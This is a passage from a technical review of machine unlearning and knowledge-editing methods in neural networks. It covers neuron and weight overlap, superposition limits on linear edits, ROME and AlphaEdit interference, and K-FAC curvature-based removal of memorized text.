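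Vahedifar and colleagues' unlearning method resets the weights that are important only for the data to be forgotten. It changes the weights that are important for both forgotten and retained data in a direction chosen to leave the loss on the retained data nearly unchanged. The method did worst when deleting a subclass, which is one kind of object within a broader group. On the 100-class picture dataset, a ResNet-18 still recognized 74.3 percent of the deleted pictures, compared with 24.0 percent for a retrained network. They attribute this to the subclass having almost the same important weights as its group.

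For language models, most measurements count neurons instead of weights and compare topics instead of forget and retain sets. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the top 1 percent of neurons for different text samples in six models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Two samples from the same domain shared 51 to 68 percent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 8 to 13 percent. Random selection would give an overlap of about 1 percent.

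*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used a stricter selection, the top 0.1 percent of neurons, in six other large models. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The index was 11 to 14 percent for tasks within one domain, such as language or physics, and 2.3 to 3.5 percent for tasks in different domains. Chance alone would give about 0.05 percent. Removing neurons from a task's own domain lowered accuracy by 18 to 26 percent, while removing the same number from another domain lowered it by 2 to 4 percent.

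These results support the argument for closely related topics but weaken it for distant ones, since most of the top neurons for physics are not among the top neurons for language. A developer who wants to remove dangerous virology and keep the rest of biology is working within one domain, where the overlap between top neurons is largest.

High overlap can also result from selecting a large share of the model. *Less is MoE* (2026) pruned a model separately for each of eight benchmarks and found that the parts it kept for any two of them overlapped by 54 to 70 percent. But if the pruning kept half of the model, the parts kept for two unrelated tasks would overlap by 50 percent by chance.

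The amount of sharing also depends on the kind of layer. Language models alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with MLP layers, which transform the information at each word. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1 percent of neurons for each of mathematics, code and general text. The Jaccard index for all three sets was 26 percent in attention layers and 8.5 percent in MLP layers. In 8-billion-parameter models of the Llama 3 family, *LED-Merging* (2025) likewise found that the neurons important for safety and those important for general usefulness overlapped more in attention layers.

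Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, found a similar pattern in the weights of models that process images and text. They computed diagonal Fisher scores for questions about a person's identity and for questions about visible details, such as hair colour. The two sets of scores were least alike in the language model's MLP layers and most alike in the parts that process the image.

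Unlearning experiments on the model Qwen2.5-VL show that low overlap in one kind of layer does not make every layer of that kind safe to edit. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 84 percent of questions about the targeted people and 83 percent about other people. Training only seven MLP layers, chosen because restoring their activations brought back lost answers, reduced these figures to 50 and 77 percent. Training seven randomly chosen MLP layers instead ruined the model, reducing both figures to 0.7 percent. Each result comes from a single run.

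Xiao and colleagues tested their hypothesis less directly, by comparing unlearning methods on TOFU. Their method starts from directions in activation space that separate the forget set from the retain set, while FILA starts from Fisher ratios of single weights. In all four combinations of two models and two loss functions, their method came closer on average to a retrained model, and every method kept at least 95 percent of the original usefulness. But their method also uses a penalty to steer changes away from the retain set's main directions, so the starting point may not account for all of the improvement.

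### Neurons with one main purpose

The argument fails for any neuron that serves a single feature, and such neurons exist. Elhage and colleagues describe them in image models but say that they seem rare in language models. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) measured how rare they are at the level of whole topics. The study recorded how active each MLP neuron was on four kinds of text in three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A neuron with no preference would have 25 percent of its activity on each kind.

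Armstrong and colleagues measured neuron activity on English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, and found that about 1 percent of neurons had more than 60 percent of their activity on one of the four. They then compared four groups of academic subjects. None of the 939,008 neurons reached 60 percent on one group, and a neuron at the 99th percentile had at most 39 percent.

They also switched off the 2 percent of neurons with the strongest preference for each kind of text while the models ran, and compared the harm with the effect of switching off random neurons. In the 7-billion-parameter model, switching off the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58, which divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 5,000. The loss on English text rose by only 0.013, so switching off neurons can clearly work for removing a language.

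It was much less selective for academic subjects than for languages. Depending on the model, accuracy fell by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points on the targeted group and 3 to 8 points on the others. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as flat damage, with the targeted group's drop at most 2.4 times that of the others. But their averages imply a ratio of nearly 4 in at least one model, so the damage was somewhat selective.

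Chinese and English text have few tokens in common, which may be why training on one mostly leaves the neurons used for the other unchanged. Biology and physics questions, by contrast, are both in English and share much of their vocabulary. The hazardous knowledge in WMDP is closer to an academic subject than to a language, so finding neurons that serve only that knowledge is unlikely to help much in removing it.

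In the subject experiment, the neurons selected for different subjects barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index of at most 1.6 percent, yet switching off one set still harmed the other subjects. The small overlap can mislead because Armstrong and colleagues ranked neurons by relative preference. A neuron with 38 percent of its activity on biomedical questions and about 20 percent on each other group enters only the biomedical set, although it is active on all of them. SSD also selects by a ratio, so the weights it picks for different targets could look separate for the same reason.

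Even the well-separated code neurons were also used for mathematics. Switching them off lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons did. The four kinds of text used to select the neurons did not include mathematics, so the selection could not have excluded neurons that mathematics also used. The test had only 150 problems, but the drop appeared in all three models.

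### How much harm follows from changing shared weights

Damage to rarely used features adds little to the average loss. In the matrix example where C appears once in 1,000 retained inputs, zeroing the second column removes three quarters of C but only 0.00075 of the squared length averaged over all retained inputs. This damage would not show up in an evaluation that reports averages. A developer who cares only about average performance can accept such an edit, but a user who needs that knowledge will lose most of it.

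A strict threshold avoids damage by selecting fewer weights, but it also leaves the target in place. In the matrix example with three equally important keys, any threshold above 2 selects nothing, so B stays intact. Foster and colleagues, who designed SSD, wrote that deleting weights outright would require a high threshold to protect the retained data, and that a high threshold greatly reduces forgetting.

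Selecting fewer neurons does not always protect the retained knowledge. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) trained a small router to turn down selected neurons. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, a stricter selection with far fewer neurons worsened both forgetting and general usefulness. The router compensated by turning each neuron down harder.

Later layers may correct small errors, much as the negative bias in Elhage and colleagues' pentagon network removes weak false readings. But the same bias increases the proportional loss when an edit weakens a true reading. In that network, an active feature gives a reading of about 1.45, which the bias lowers by 0.45 to 1. If an edit removes a tenth of the feature's squared length, the reading falls to about 1.3 before the bias and about 0.85 after it. A later step could still work if it depends only on whether the feature is present, but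 not if it depends on the feature's exact strength.

Armstrong and colleagues' random deletions suggest that language models can absorb some of the damage from losing neurons, but not all of it. Switching off a random 2 percent of neurons lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 37.3 to 29.3 percent in one model and from 40.7 to 34.0 percent in another. In the smallest model, accuracy rose from 30.7 to 36.0 percent, which is probably noise, since with only 150 problems each figure is uncertain by about 4 points.

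Training during the edit can also repair harm to shared neurons. In *SIMU*, Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) looked for neurons important to the forget set in OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model, and restricted unlearning in its MLP layers to those neurons. One version changed only the 1,768 neurons important to the forget set alone. Another also changed neurons important to both the forget and retain sets, for a total of 14,968. The paper's counts are not all consistent, but the shared neurons far outnumbered those important only to the forget set.

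The wider selection of neurons kept slightly more of the retained knowledge, which suggests that changing shared neurons does not always cause damage. Agarwal and colleagues trained on both datasets at once, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set, so training could correct harm to retained knowledge as it arose. In both versions, training also changed the attention layers freely, which may have made the choice of MLP neurons less important.

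*CLUE* (2025) reports that the overlap can change during such training. After shared neurons were trained on both objectives, a smaller proportion of neurons was important to both datasets and a larger proportion was important only to the forget set. The argument therefore applies most strongly to methods like SSD, which change the selected weights once without further training.

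## How overlapping directions limit every linear edit

Editing along a feature's direction avoids the damage caused by working along the wrong axes, but not the damage caused by overlap. In the example with three keys 120 degrees apart, removing B's direction also removed a quarter of A and a quarter of C. No linear edit could have removed B and kept both A and C intact.

A linear edit multiplies a layer's activations by a fixed matrix P, or adds a fixed matrix Δ to the weights applied to those activations. Changing the weights from M to MP has the same effect on the layer's output as applying P to its input. Deleting single weights and removing a direction are both linear edits. A linear edit applies the same rule to every input, whichever features are active.

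### When the retained features fill the space

Suppose a linear edit P leaves every retained feature unchanged, so that Pr = r for each retained direction r. If the retained directions span the layer's space, the target's direction t is a weighted sum of them, c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …. The edit then leaves the target unchanged too, because Pt = c₁Pr₁ + c₂Pr₂ + … = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … = t. The same holds for every direction in the space, so P must be the identity matrix. In the 120-degree example, B equals −A − C, so any linear edit that preserves A and C also preserves B.

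The same holds for a change to the weights. If Δr = 0 for every retained direction, then Δt = 0 as well.

If the retained features span a layer's space, no linear edit can remove the target feature and leave all of them unchanged. In a layer with d dimensions, d independent retained features are enough to span the space. When there are many more features than dimensions, the retained features will probably span it. Without superposition, the features are independent, so the target is not a weighted sum of the others, and a linear edit can remove it exactly even if the features overlap.

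Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers*, found that some trained models have no dimensions left for an edit that keeps other scores unchanged. They studied knowledge graph embeddings, small models that represent each person, place or thing as a vector and use the vectors to score possible facts, such as a person's occupation. The vectors had 256 dimensions, and each independent score that the edit must leave unchanged uses up one of them. The edits raised the score of a correct answer instead of removing one, but the same algebra applies to removal.

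Of the 16 relations with at least 1,000 facts to protect, 15 left no free dimension. In one type of model, only 191 of 11,339 possible edits (1.7 percent) could raise the target's score and leave every protected score unchanged. Of the rest, 6,410 had no free dimension, and 4,738 had one, but moving along it did not change the target's score.

### The cost of keeping one feature and removing another

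Even two features can be hard to separate. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this with a small autoencoder, a network like Elhage and colleagues' toy model but with separate weights for compressing and reconstructing. The input has 16 made-up features, each present 10 percent of the time with a strength between 0.2 and 1. An encoder turns them into four numbers, h = Ex, and a decoder reconstructs the input as ReLU(Uh + b). The researchers set the cosine ρ between the directions of two features, A and B, and held the encoder fixed in their main experiments.

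The usual way to remove B is to delete the part of h that lies along B's direction. This leaves A with 1 − ρ² of its squared length. An oblique projection can remove B and keep all of A, but it has to stretch vectors in some other direction.

If A has length 1, it has a part of length ρ along B and a part of length √(1 − ρ²) perpendicular to B. The edit deletes the part along B, so it must rebuild all of A from the perpendicular part. It therefore stretches the perpendicular direction by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). Samanta and colleagues prove that no linear edit can remove B and preserve A with less amplification.

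| Cosine between A and B | Share of A lost if the edit deletes B's direction | Least amplification that keeps A whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 7.09 |
| 1 or −1 | 1 | impossible |

A linear edit that removes feature B while preserving feature A causes little distortion when the cosine between them is 0.5. At 0.99, the edit multiplies any noise along the direction perpendicular to A in the plane of A and B by seven, and the result looks like A. The same happens to any part of a third feature that lies along that direction. If A and B point in opposite directions, any linear edit that preserves A also preserves B, because B is a multiple of A.

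The proof also covers imperfect edits. Suppose the cosine between A and B is 0.99 and the edit can amplify its input by at most a factor of 2. An edit that removes B completely must then shift A by at least 72 percent of A's length. If the edit instead leaves some of B in place so that the errors for A and B are equal, each error must be at least 36 percent.

Samanta and colleagues then tested the impossible case on 30 trained models with A and B in opposite directions. Deleting B's direction raised the mean squared error of A's output from 0.020 to 0.046. They also tried LEACE, a method that changes activations as little as possible while making a concept undetectable to any linear predictor, and A's error rose to 0.044. Both edits made A's output useless, since always outputting zero would give an error of about 0.041, based on how often A is present and how strong it is.

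LEACE met its guarantee, which covers the removal of B but not the effect on A. The average error of the 15 outputs other than B rose much less than A's error, from 0.0228 to about 0.027. When B's direction was deleted, A alone accounted for roughly a third of the total increase.

### Interference in an associative memory

The same problem arises in editing facts in language models. The second weight matrix in an MLP layer, W, turns a key k into a value Wk. ROME, an editing method from 2022, treats this matrix as an associative memory in which the key represents a subject, such as a person, and the value contains facts about it. To edit one fact, ROME adds to W a change Δ that gives the edited key e its new value while changing the values of a large sample of other keys as little as possible.

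Let δ be the difference between the new value and the old one, and let C be the sum of kkᵀ over the sample. The best change is then

Δ = δ eᵀC⁻¹ / (eᵀC⁻¹e)

Applying Δ to e gives exactly δ, as intended. Applying it to any other key k gives

Δk = p(e, k) δ, where p(e, k) = eᵀC⁻¹k / (eᵀC⁻¹e)

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) derived this interference term in *Knowledge in Superposition*. Every other key receives a fraction p of the edit. If the edit sets the value of e to zero, every other key loses p times the original value of e. The interference vanishes only if p is zero.

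The matrix C⁻¹ in the formula rescales the space so that the keys vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening. The coefficient p measures overlap after this rescaling, so two keys can overlap in the original space without interfering. Whitening removes all interference between n independent keys if n is at most the number of dimensions d.

With more keys than dimensions, some interference must remain. The whitened overlaps form a projection matrix of rank d, so if the keys are evenly spread, the squares of p over all the other keys add up to n/d − 1. For the three keys in two dimensions, the sum is 0.5, because p is −0.5 for each of the other two keys. For 10,000 keys in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is 9, which averages 0.0009 per key, so each edit disturbs thousands of facts, most of them very slightly.

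Hu and colleagues computed p for every pair among 128 subjects in 11 language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They found nonzero interference in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large. Within a model family, the values were more concentrated around zero in larger models. Interference was generally greater in later layers than in earlier ones.

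They judged the amount of superposition by the kurtosis of these values, taking higher kurtosis to mean less superposition. Kurtosis is high when most values are tiny and a few are extreme. It is a loose measure of superposition because a handful of badly entangled pairs also raises it, and an edit damages those pairs most.

One such pair was Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, with p above 0.95 in the first layer of four models. Editing that layer to make French one man's native language also makes it the other's. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning. But Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 had a p of 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The two men share a first name and their surnames end in the same letters, and both version numbers end in ".1", so the first layer may be responding mostly to spelling. Under either explanation,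 the largest overlaps do not obviously come from a lack of room.

The interference could also explain why repeated edits ruin a model. After many edits, the disturbance to each original fact is the sum of all the terms p(e, k)δ. 100 edits disturb a fact about ten times as much as one edit if the terms point in random directions, and 100 times as much if they point in the same direction. Hu and colleagues note that ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, make models unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits, and they call superposition the fundamental reason.

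That conclusion is too strong. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, trace the failures to overfitting on the edited facts and uncontrolled growth in the size of the edited matrix. By stopping each edit early and limiting that growth, they made 10,000 successive edits without loss of performance on other tasks. This is compatible with the superposition account because the disturbance is the product of p and δ. Superposition sets a minimum for p, but an editor can still keep δ small.

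### Projecting edits away from retained knowledge

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the interference altogether. Their method collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions those keys use. It then builds a matrix P that deletes these directions, leaving only the null space of the retained keys, and adds ΔP to the weights instead of Δ. For any retained key k, Pk is zero, so the edit has no effect on it.

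The dimension of the null space is the key dimension d minus the number of linearly independent retained keys. Keys have 16,384 dimensions in GPT-J and 6,400 in GPT2-XL. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that d independent keys are enough to fill the space, while MEMIT's standard procedure collects about 44 million keys. Once the keys fill the space, the null space contains only the zero vector, so by the spanning argument, an edit that preserves the output for every retained key changes nothing.

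AlphaEdit still works because its null space is approximate. Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the retained keys have only small components along it, below a fixed threshold. Each edit therefore leaks a little into retained knowledge. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured this leakage on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found that it grew steadily over 2,000 edits, often exceeding the leakage from MEMIT, which uses no projection.

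*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on the same kind of model, only a few dozen directions exceeded the threshold, so the projection P removed very little and was almost the identity matrix. Switching it off made little difference to the results. Most of AlphaEdit's protection came from a separate penalty on the size of the edit. Lowering the threshold so that P deleted more directions preserved more of the neighbouring facts, but far fewer edits took effect because the deleted directions had also carried the facts being edited.

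For unlearning, this trade-off is worst when the knowledge to remove is closely related to knowledge the model should keep. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that the projection weakens an edit most when its key lies largely in directions that existing keys already occupy. Hazardous virology probably shares directions with the rest of virology, so the projection would weaken an edit that removes it.

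Successive edits fill more of the null space, because the method must also protect each new fact. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that AlphaEdit worked up to about 3,000 edits and failed near 5,000, and they suggest that the null space may have filled up. On GPT2-XL, the share of successful edits fell from 99.5 percent after 2,000 edits to 49.2 percent after 5,000 and stayed there. On GPT-J, it fell from 99.8 to 48.3 percent, then returned to 97.8 percent after 10,000. A full null space is a poor explanation for the drop on GPT-J, since 5,000 edits can occupy less than a third of its 16,384 dimensions, and further edits would not empty the space.

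### The size of the damage

A linear edit removes part of other features even when their directions overlap only by chance. In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosines between a feature's direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random direction accounts for 1/d of the feature's squared length on average. Deleting m random perpendicular directions therefore removes about m/d of every other feature's squared length. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, common in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, deleting one direction removes 0.02 percent and deleting 400 removes about 10 percent. Arranging the features differently would not help much, because when features far outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap cannot fall much below 1/d.

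Removing a single fact along its own direction should therefore barely affect the average other feature, while removing a broad topic with hundreds of features should affect it noticeably. Experiments with random directions mostly support the prediction for a single direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a random direction from all 80 layers of a language model in two tests of 50 responses each. The behaviour of interest appeared 19 and 23 times, compared with 21 and 23 without the edit, although the wording of most responses changed.

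But a small share of squared length can still affect behaviour. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), removing one random direction from a space of 5,376 dimensions changed about 4 to 25 percent of a model's choices between pairs of options. Some of those choices may already have been nearly tied.

The estimate is also too optimistic for directions that a model uses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) made the same m/d estimate for random directions but found that directions linked to a learned persona carried a much larger share of the activations.

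Related features also overlap more than they would by chance. *TANSAR* (2026) simulated an associative memory with 1,024 dimensions in which all keys shared a weak common direction and keys on the same topic shared a stronger one. At a fixed level of error, the memory held 58 associations, compared with 257 for random keys. At the strengths used in the simulation, two keys on the same topic have a cosine of about 0.34. Removing one key's direction would remove about 12 percent of another key on the same topic, but only about 0.3 percent of a key on a different topic.

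### Ways around the limit

Sparsity limits the noise that overlapping features add to one another's readings. *Emergent phases of superposition* shows in a toy model that the variance of this noise grows in proportion to the average number of active features. If few features are active, a reading that has lost 10 percent still stands out from the noise. However, sparsity does not reduce the loss itself. Deleting B's direction removes the same share of A every time A is active, even if B almost never occurs.

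An editor can also give up exact preservation. Lai and colleagues counted an edit as safe if it moved the target into the top ten answers without pushing any protected answer out. Without protection, 23 percent of edits were safe. Strict protection displaced no protected answers, but only about 1 percent of edits succeeded. Protecting only the most heavily used directions made 33 to 35 percent of edits safe and cut the average number of displaced answers from about 14 to 1.2, though most edits still failed to move the target into the top ten or displaced a protected answer.

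The spanning argument doesn't apply to nonlinear edits, because they can treat B differently from a weighted sum of other features. In the 120-degree example, we could measure the activations along B's direction and subtract that component only if the reading is positive. B alone gives a reading of 1, so the edit removes it. A or C alone gives −0.5, so the edit leaves it unchanged. If A and B are equally active together, the reading is only 0.5, and the edit removes only half of B. If other features overlapped positively with B, the edit would need a threshold high enough to ignore the readings they produce, and it would then miss B when B is only weakly active.

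*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes between features that a linear readout can recover and features that only a nonlinear readout can recover. Two features that point in opposite directions and rarely occur together need a nonlinear readout. In the autoencoder, Samanta and colleagues suppressed B by retraining only the decoder, which ends in a ReLU, and A's error stayed at 0.020. But the encoder still represented B, and restoring one bias brought back part of B's output.

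Some editing methods act only on chosen inputs. GRACE, for example, stores edits in a separate codebook and leaves the original weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods, including GRACE, after 1,000 edits. On Llama 3, GRACE preserved neighbouring facts best, scoring 78 percent, but only 22 percent of its edits took effect. On two other models, it preserved neighbouring facts no better than several ordinary methods. Yang and colleagues have a rival method, and their comparison covers replacing facts, not removing them. Methods like GRACE must also detect which inputs to act on, which is hard if the knowledge to be removed resembles knowledge that should stay.

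Finally, the spanning argument depends on the features keeping their directions, and further training can move them. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train during suppression, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.002, and the average error of the other outputs fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152. Most of that improvement came from training the encoder, since doing so without suppressing B lowered the error to 0.0165. Still, training with suppression reduced B's share of the space without raising the average error of the other features.

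## Curvature measured along directions instead of single weights

An edit along a direction does less damage than an edit to single weights, but the editor must first find the right direction. Curvature can also help with this search. Martens and Grosse introduced K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) in 2015 to speed up training. It estimates the curvature of the loss along directions that combine many weights.

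### How K-FAC works

A weight matrix W turns an input a into an output s = Wa. For one token, let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to s. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the weight in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ. The Fisher information entry for this weight and the one in row k and column l is the average of gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ over many tokens.

K-FAC simplifies this in two ways. It ignores interactions between weights in different matrices, and it treats the inputs a as independent of the gradients g. The average then splits into a product of two averages, GᵢₖAⱼₗ, where

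A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ

A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has about 281 trillion entries. A and G together have only about 34 million.

The eigenvectors vⱼ of A are perpendicular directions in the input space, and the eigenvalue μⱼ is the average squared size of the input along vⱼ. G has eigenvectors uᵢ in the output space, and its eigenvalue λᵢ is large if the output along uᵢ strongly affects the log-probability. Each pair of uᵢ and vⱼ gives a component uᵢvⱼᵀ, a matrix of the same shape as W that responds only to input along vⱼ and produces output only along uᵢ. The curvature along this component is λᵢμⱼ. W is a weighted sum of all the components, with coefficients Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

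In the earlier example with two keys at right angles, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, every weight was equally important to both keys. Suppose the first key makes up 90 percent of the inputs. Both diagonal entries of A are 0.5, so single-weight scores still cannot separate the keys. But the off-diagonal entries are 0.4, and the eigenvectors of A are the two keys, with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1.

Superposition weakens this advantage. Eigenvectors are perpendicular, and there are only as many as the layer has dimensions, so they cannot match a larger number of overlapping features. For three equally common keys 120 degrees apart, A is half the identity matrix, so the curvature is the same in every direction and K-FAC cannot pick out any of the keys.

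### Removing the flattest components

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses K-FAC to remove memorized text from language models. The edit ranks the components of a weight matrix by curvature, λᵢμⱼ, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total curvature, and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero. If G has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2 and A has 0.9 and 0.1, the four components have curvatures of 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. The edit keeps only the first component if the share is 60 percent, and the first two if it is 75 percent.

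The rule ignores the coefficients Cᵢⱼ, even though deleting a component raises the loss by about ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². Deleting a component with low curvature can therefore still raise the loss significantly if its coefficient is large.

Removing flat components is consistent with earlier studies that found the loss to be sharply curved around memorized examples, because a direction can be very sharp for one example and nearly flat on average. A model that has memorized a passage word for word can lose it after a small change to the right weights, but each passage is sensitive to a different direction. Suppose 1,000 memorized passages each have a curvature of 100 along a direction that affects no other passage, and all of them also use a shared direction with a curvature of 1. Averaged over the passages, each passage's own direction has a curvature of 0.1, while the shared direction has a curvature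 of 1.

Merullo and colleagues found the expected pattern in OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public. They computed A and G from about 20 million tokens, drawing the labels from the model's own predictions, as the true Fisher information requires. At one layer, memorized text produced 23 percent more activation than ordinary text along the flattest half of the directions, while ordinary text produced 26 percent more along the sharpest tenth. Memorized and ordinary text therefore share most directions to some extent.

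They then edited three of the model's 32 layers. In each, they kept 60 percent of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices. One test gave the model 64 tokens of a memorized training passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. Another checked the last eight tokens of famous quotations. The comparison method, BalancedSubnet, learns which individual weights to switch off by raising the loss on memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. A further edit, labelled SVD, split each matrix into its singular components, which depend only on the weights and not on any data, and removed the smallest.

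| Method | Training passages recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about ordinary text, and a value of 19 corresponds to choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. All three edits raised perplexity by about a fifth. After the K-FAC edit, the output still matched at least three quarters of the tokens on 23.8 percent of the quotations.

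The quotations were not in BalancedSubnet's forget set, so leaving 60 percent of them in place is a failure only if the aim is to remove memorized text in general. For a developer who wants to remove only chosen passages, it is closer to the desired result. BalancedSubnet removed most of its targets by changing single weights, and it harmed factual recall and mathematics less than the K-FAC edit did. It kept 98 percent of the original score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and 90 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the K-FAC edit kept 83 and 66 percent.

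BalancedSubnet caused other damage. The edited model often answered memorized prompts, and occasionally ordinary ones, by repeating the word "measure". Its accuracy at sorting words fell from 13.6 to 0.4 percent. It averaged 46.3 percent over 27 reasoning tasks, compared with 47.5 for K-FAC and 49.9 for the original model. The comparison does not show that directions are always better units than weights. A mask trained on both kinds of data can do much better than scores computed once for each weight.

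The SVD result also raises doubts about how much curvature contributes, because SVD did about as well as K-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's largest singular components may line up with the main directions of its inputs, but they did not test this directly. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7 percent of quotations, compared with 39.6 percent for SVD. Both edits found their directions without memorized passages, but Merullo and colleagues used such passages to choose which layers to edit.

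K-FAC also did better on image classifiers, where memorization is easier to define. The researchers trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on a million images, 10 percent of which had random labels that the network could learn only by memorizing. They then edited its first and last MLP layers, keeping 75 percent of the curvature.

| Edit | Random labels still predicted (%) | True labels predicted for those images (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) |
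|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| SVD | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
| K-FAC | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |

The K-FAC edit made the network more accurate on new images. A network trained without random labels reached 77.2 percent, so the edit recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to random labels. Unlike most memorized facts, which are correct and useful, random labels are wrong and no other prediction depends on them, so they are unusually easy to remove without harm.

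### What else the edit removes

In OLMo-2 7B, the damage from the K-FAC edit depended on the kind of task.

| Task | Share of original performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

The edit harmed recall more than reading. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 64.8 percent when the model answered from memory, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 percent when it also received a relevant article.

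On one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a set of harder exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 percent. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized individual sums or was using a precise general method that depends on narrowly used directions.

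The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent of its original value, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city hardly changed. The researchers ordered these relations by a rough proxy for their frequency in training text, so the trend is more reliable than the exact order. We would expect this trend from an edit based on average curvature.

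The edit therefore isolates the components that few inputs use. These include components for memorized passages and rare facts, and some of those for arithmetic. A developer can decide how many of these components to remove but not which ones, because the method has no forget set. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed any memory completely.

### Comparing the forget set with the retain set

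To remove a chosen capability, a method has to measure curvature along directions on the forget set as well. SSD's ratio is easy to apply to directions instead of weights. It becomes the forget curvature along a direction divided by the retain curvature along the same direction. *CBD* (2026) uses this ratio to choose its directions, adding a small constant to the retain curvature to keep the division stable.

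For the two keys at right angles, every single weight has a ratio of 1. The direction of the key to be forgotten has no retain curvature, so its ratio is infinite. For the three overlapping keys, the best single weights have a ratio of 2, and B's direction has a ratio of 4, which is finite because the keys overlap.

ReGLU, the method that Xiao and colleagues developed from their superposition hypothesis, uses a difference instead of a ratio. It looks for a change ΔW to a weight matrix that makes this quantity large:

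(1 − β) × average of ‖ΔWx‖² on the forget set − β × average of ‖ΔWx‖² on the retain set

Here x is an input to the layer, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the retain set counts. A direction that hardly affects either set scores close to zero, so ReGLU avoids SSD's problem of selecting weights that have almost no effect.

The quantity has no maximum unless the size of ΔW is limited, since doubling ΔW multiplies it by four. Xiao and colleagues therefore consider only changes that project the layer's existing output onto a fixed number of perpendicular directions. Let F and R be the averages of hhᵀ over the layer's outputs h on the forget and retain sets. The directions that maximize the quantity are the leading eigenvectors of (1 − β)F − βR. ReGLU uses them to initialize an adapter, as FILA does with its Fisher ratios. During training, ReGLU penalizes adapter output along the 128 main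 directions of the retain set's outputs.

Xiao and colleagues compared ReGLU with FILA and with VILA, a successor that corrects FILA's Fisher estimate for cases where the average slope is not zero. They used two training losses, GD and IHL. GD combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. IHL (inverted hinge loss) lowers the probability of the correct token and raises that of the most likely alternative. Unlike gradient ascent, IHL is bounded.

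The TOFU figures in the table are averages of the base-10 logarithm of the p-value from a test of whether the edited model behaves differently from a retrained one. Zero is the best possible score, and each step of −1 means a p-value ten times smaller. The WMDP figures are Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, where lower is better. Its accuracy before editing was 54.6 percent.

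| Test, model and loss | Ordinary adapter | FILA | VILA | ReGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Phi-1.5B, GD | −10.3 | −7.5 | −9.3 | −7.3 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5B, IHL | −8.4 | −7.4 | −7.8 | −4.4 |
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B, GD | −10.1 | −9.7 | −10.3 | −8.9 |
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B, IHL | −11.3 | −6.9 | −7.2 | −2.4 |
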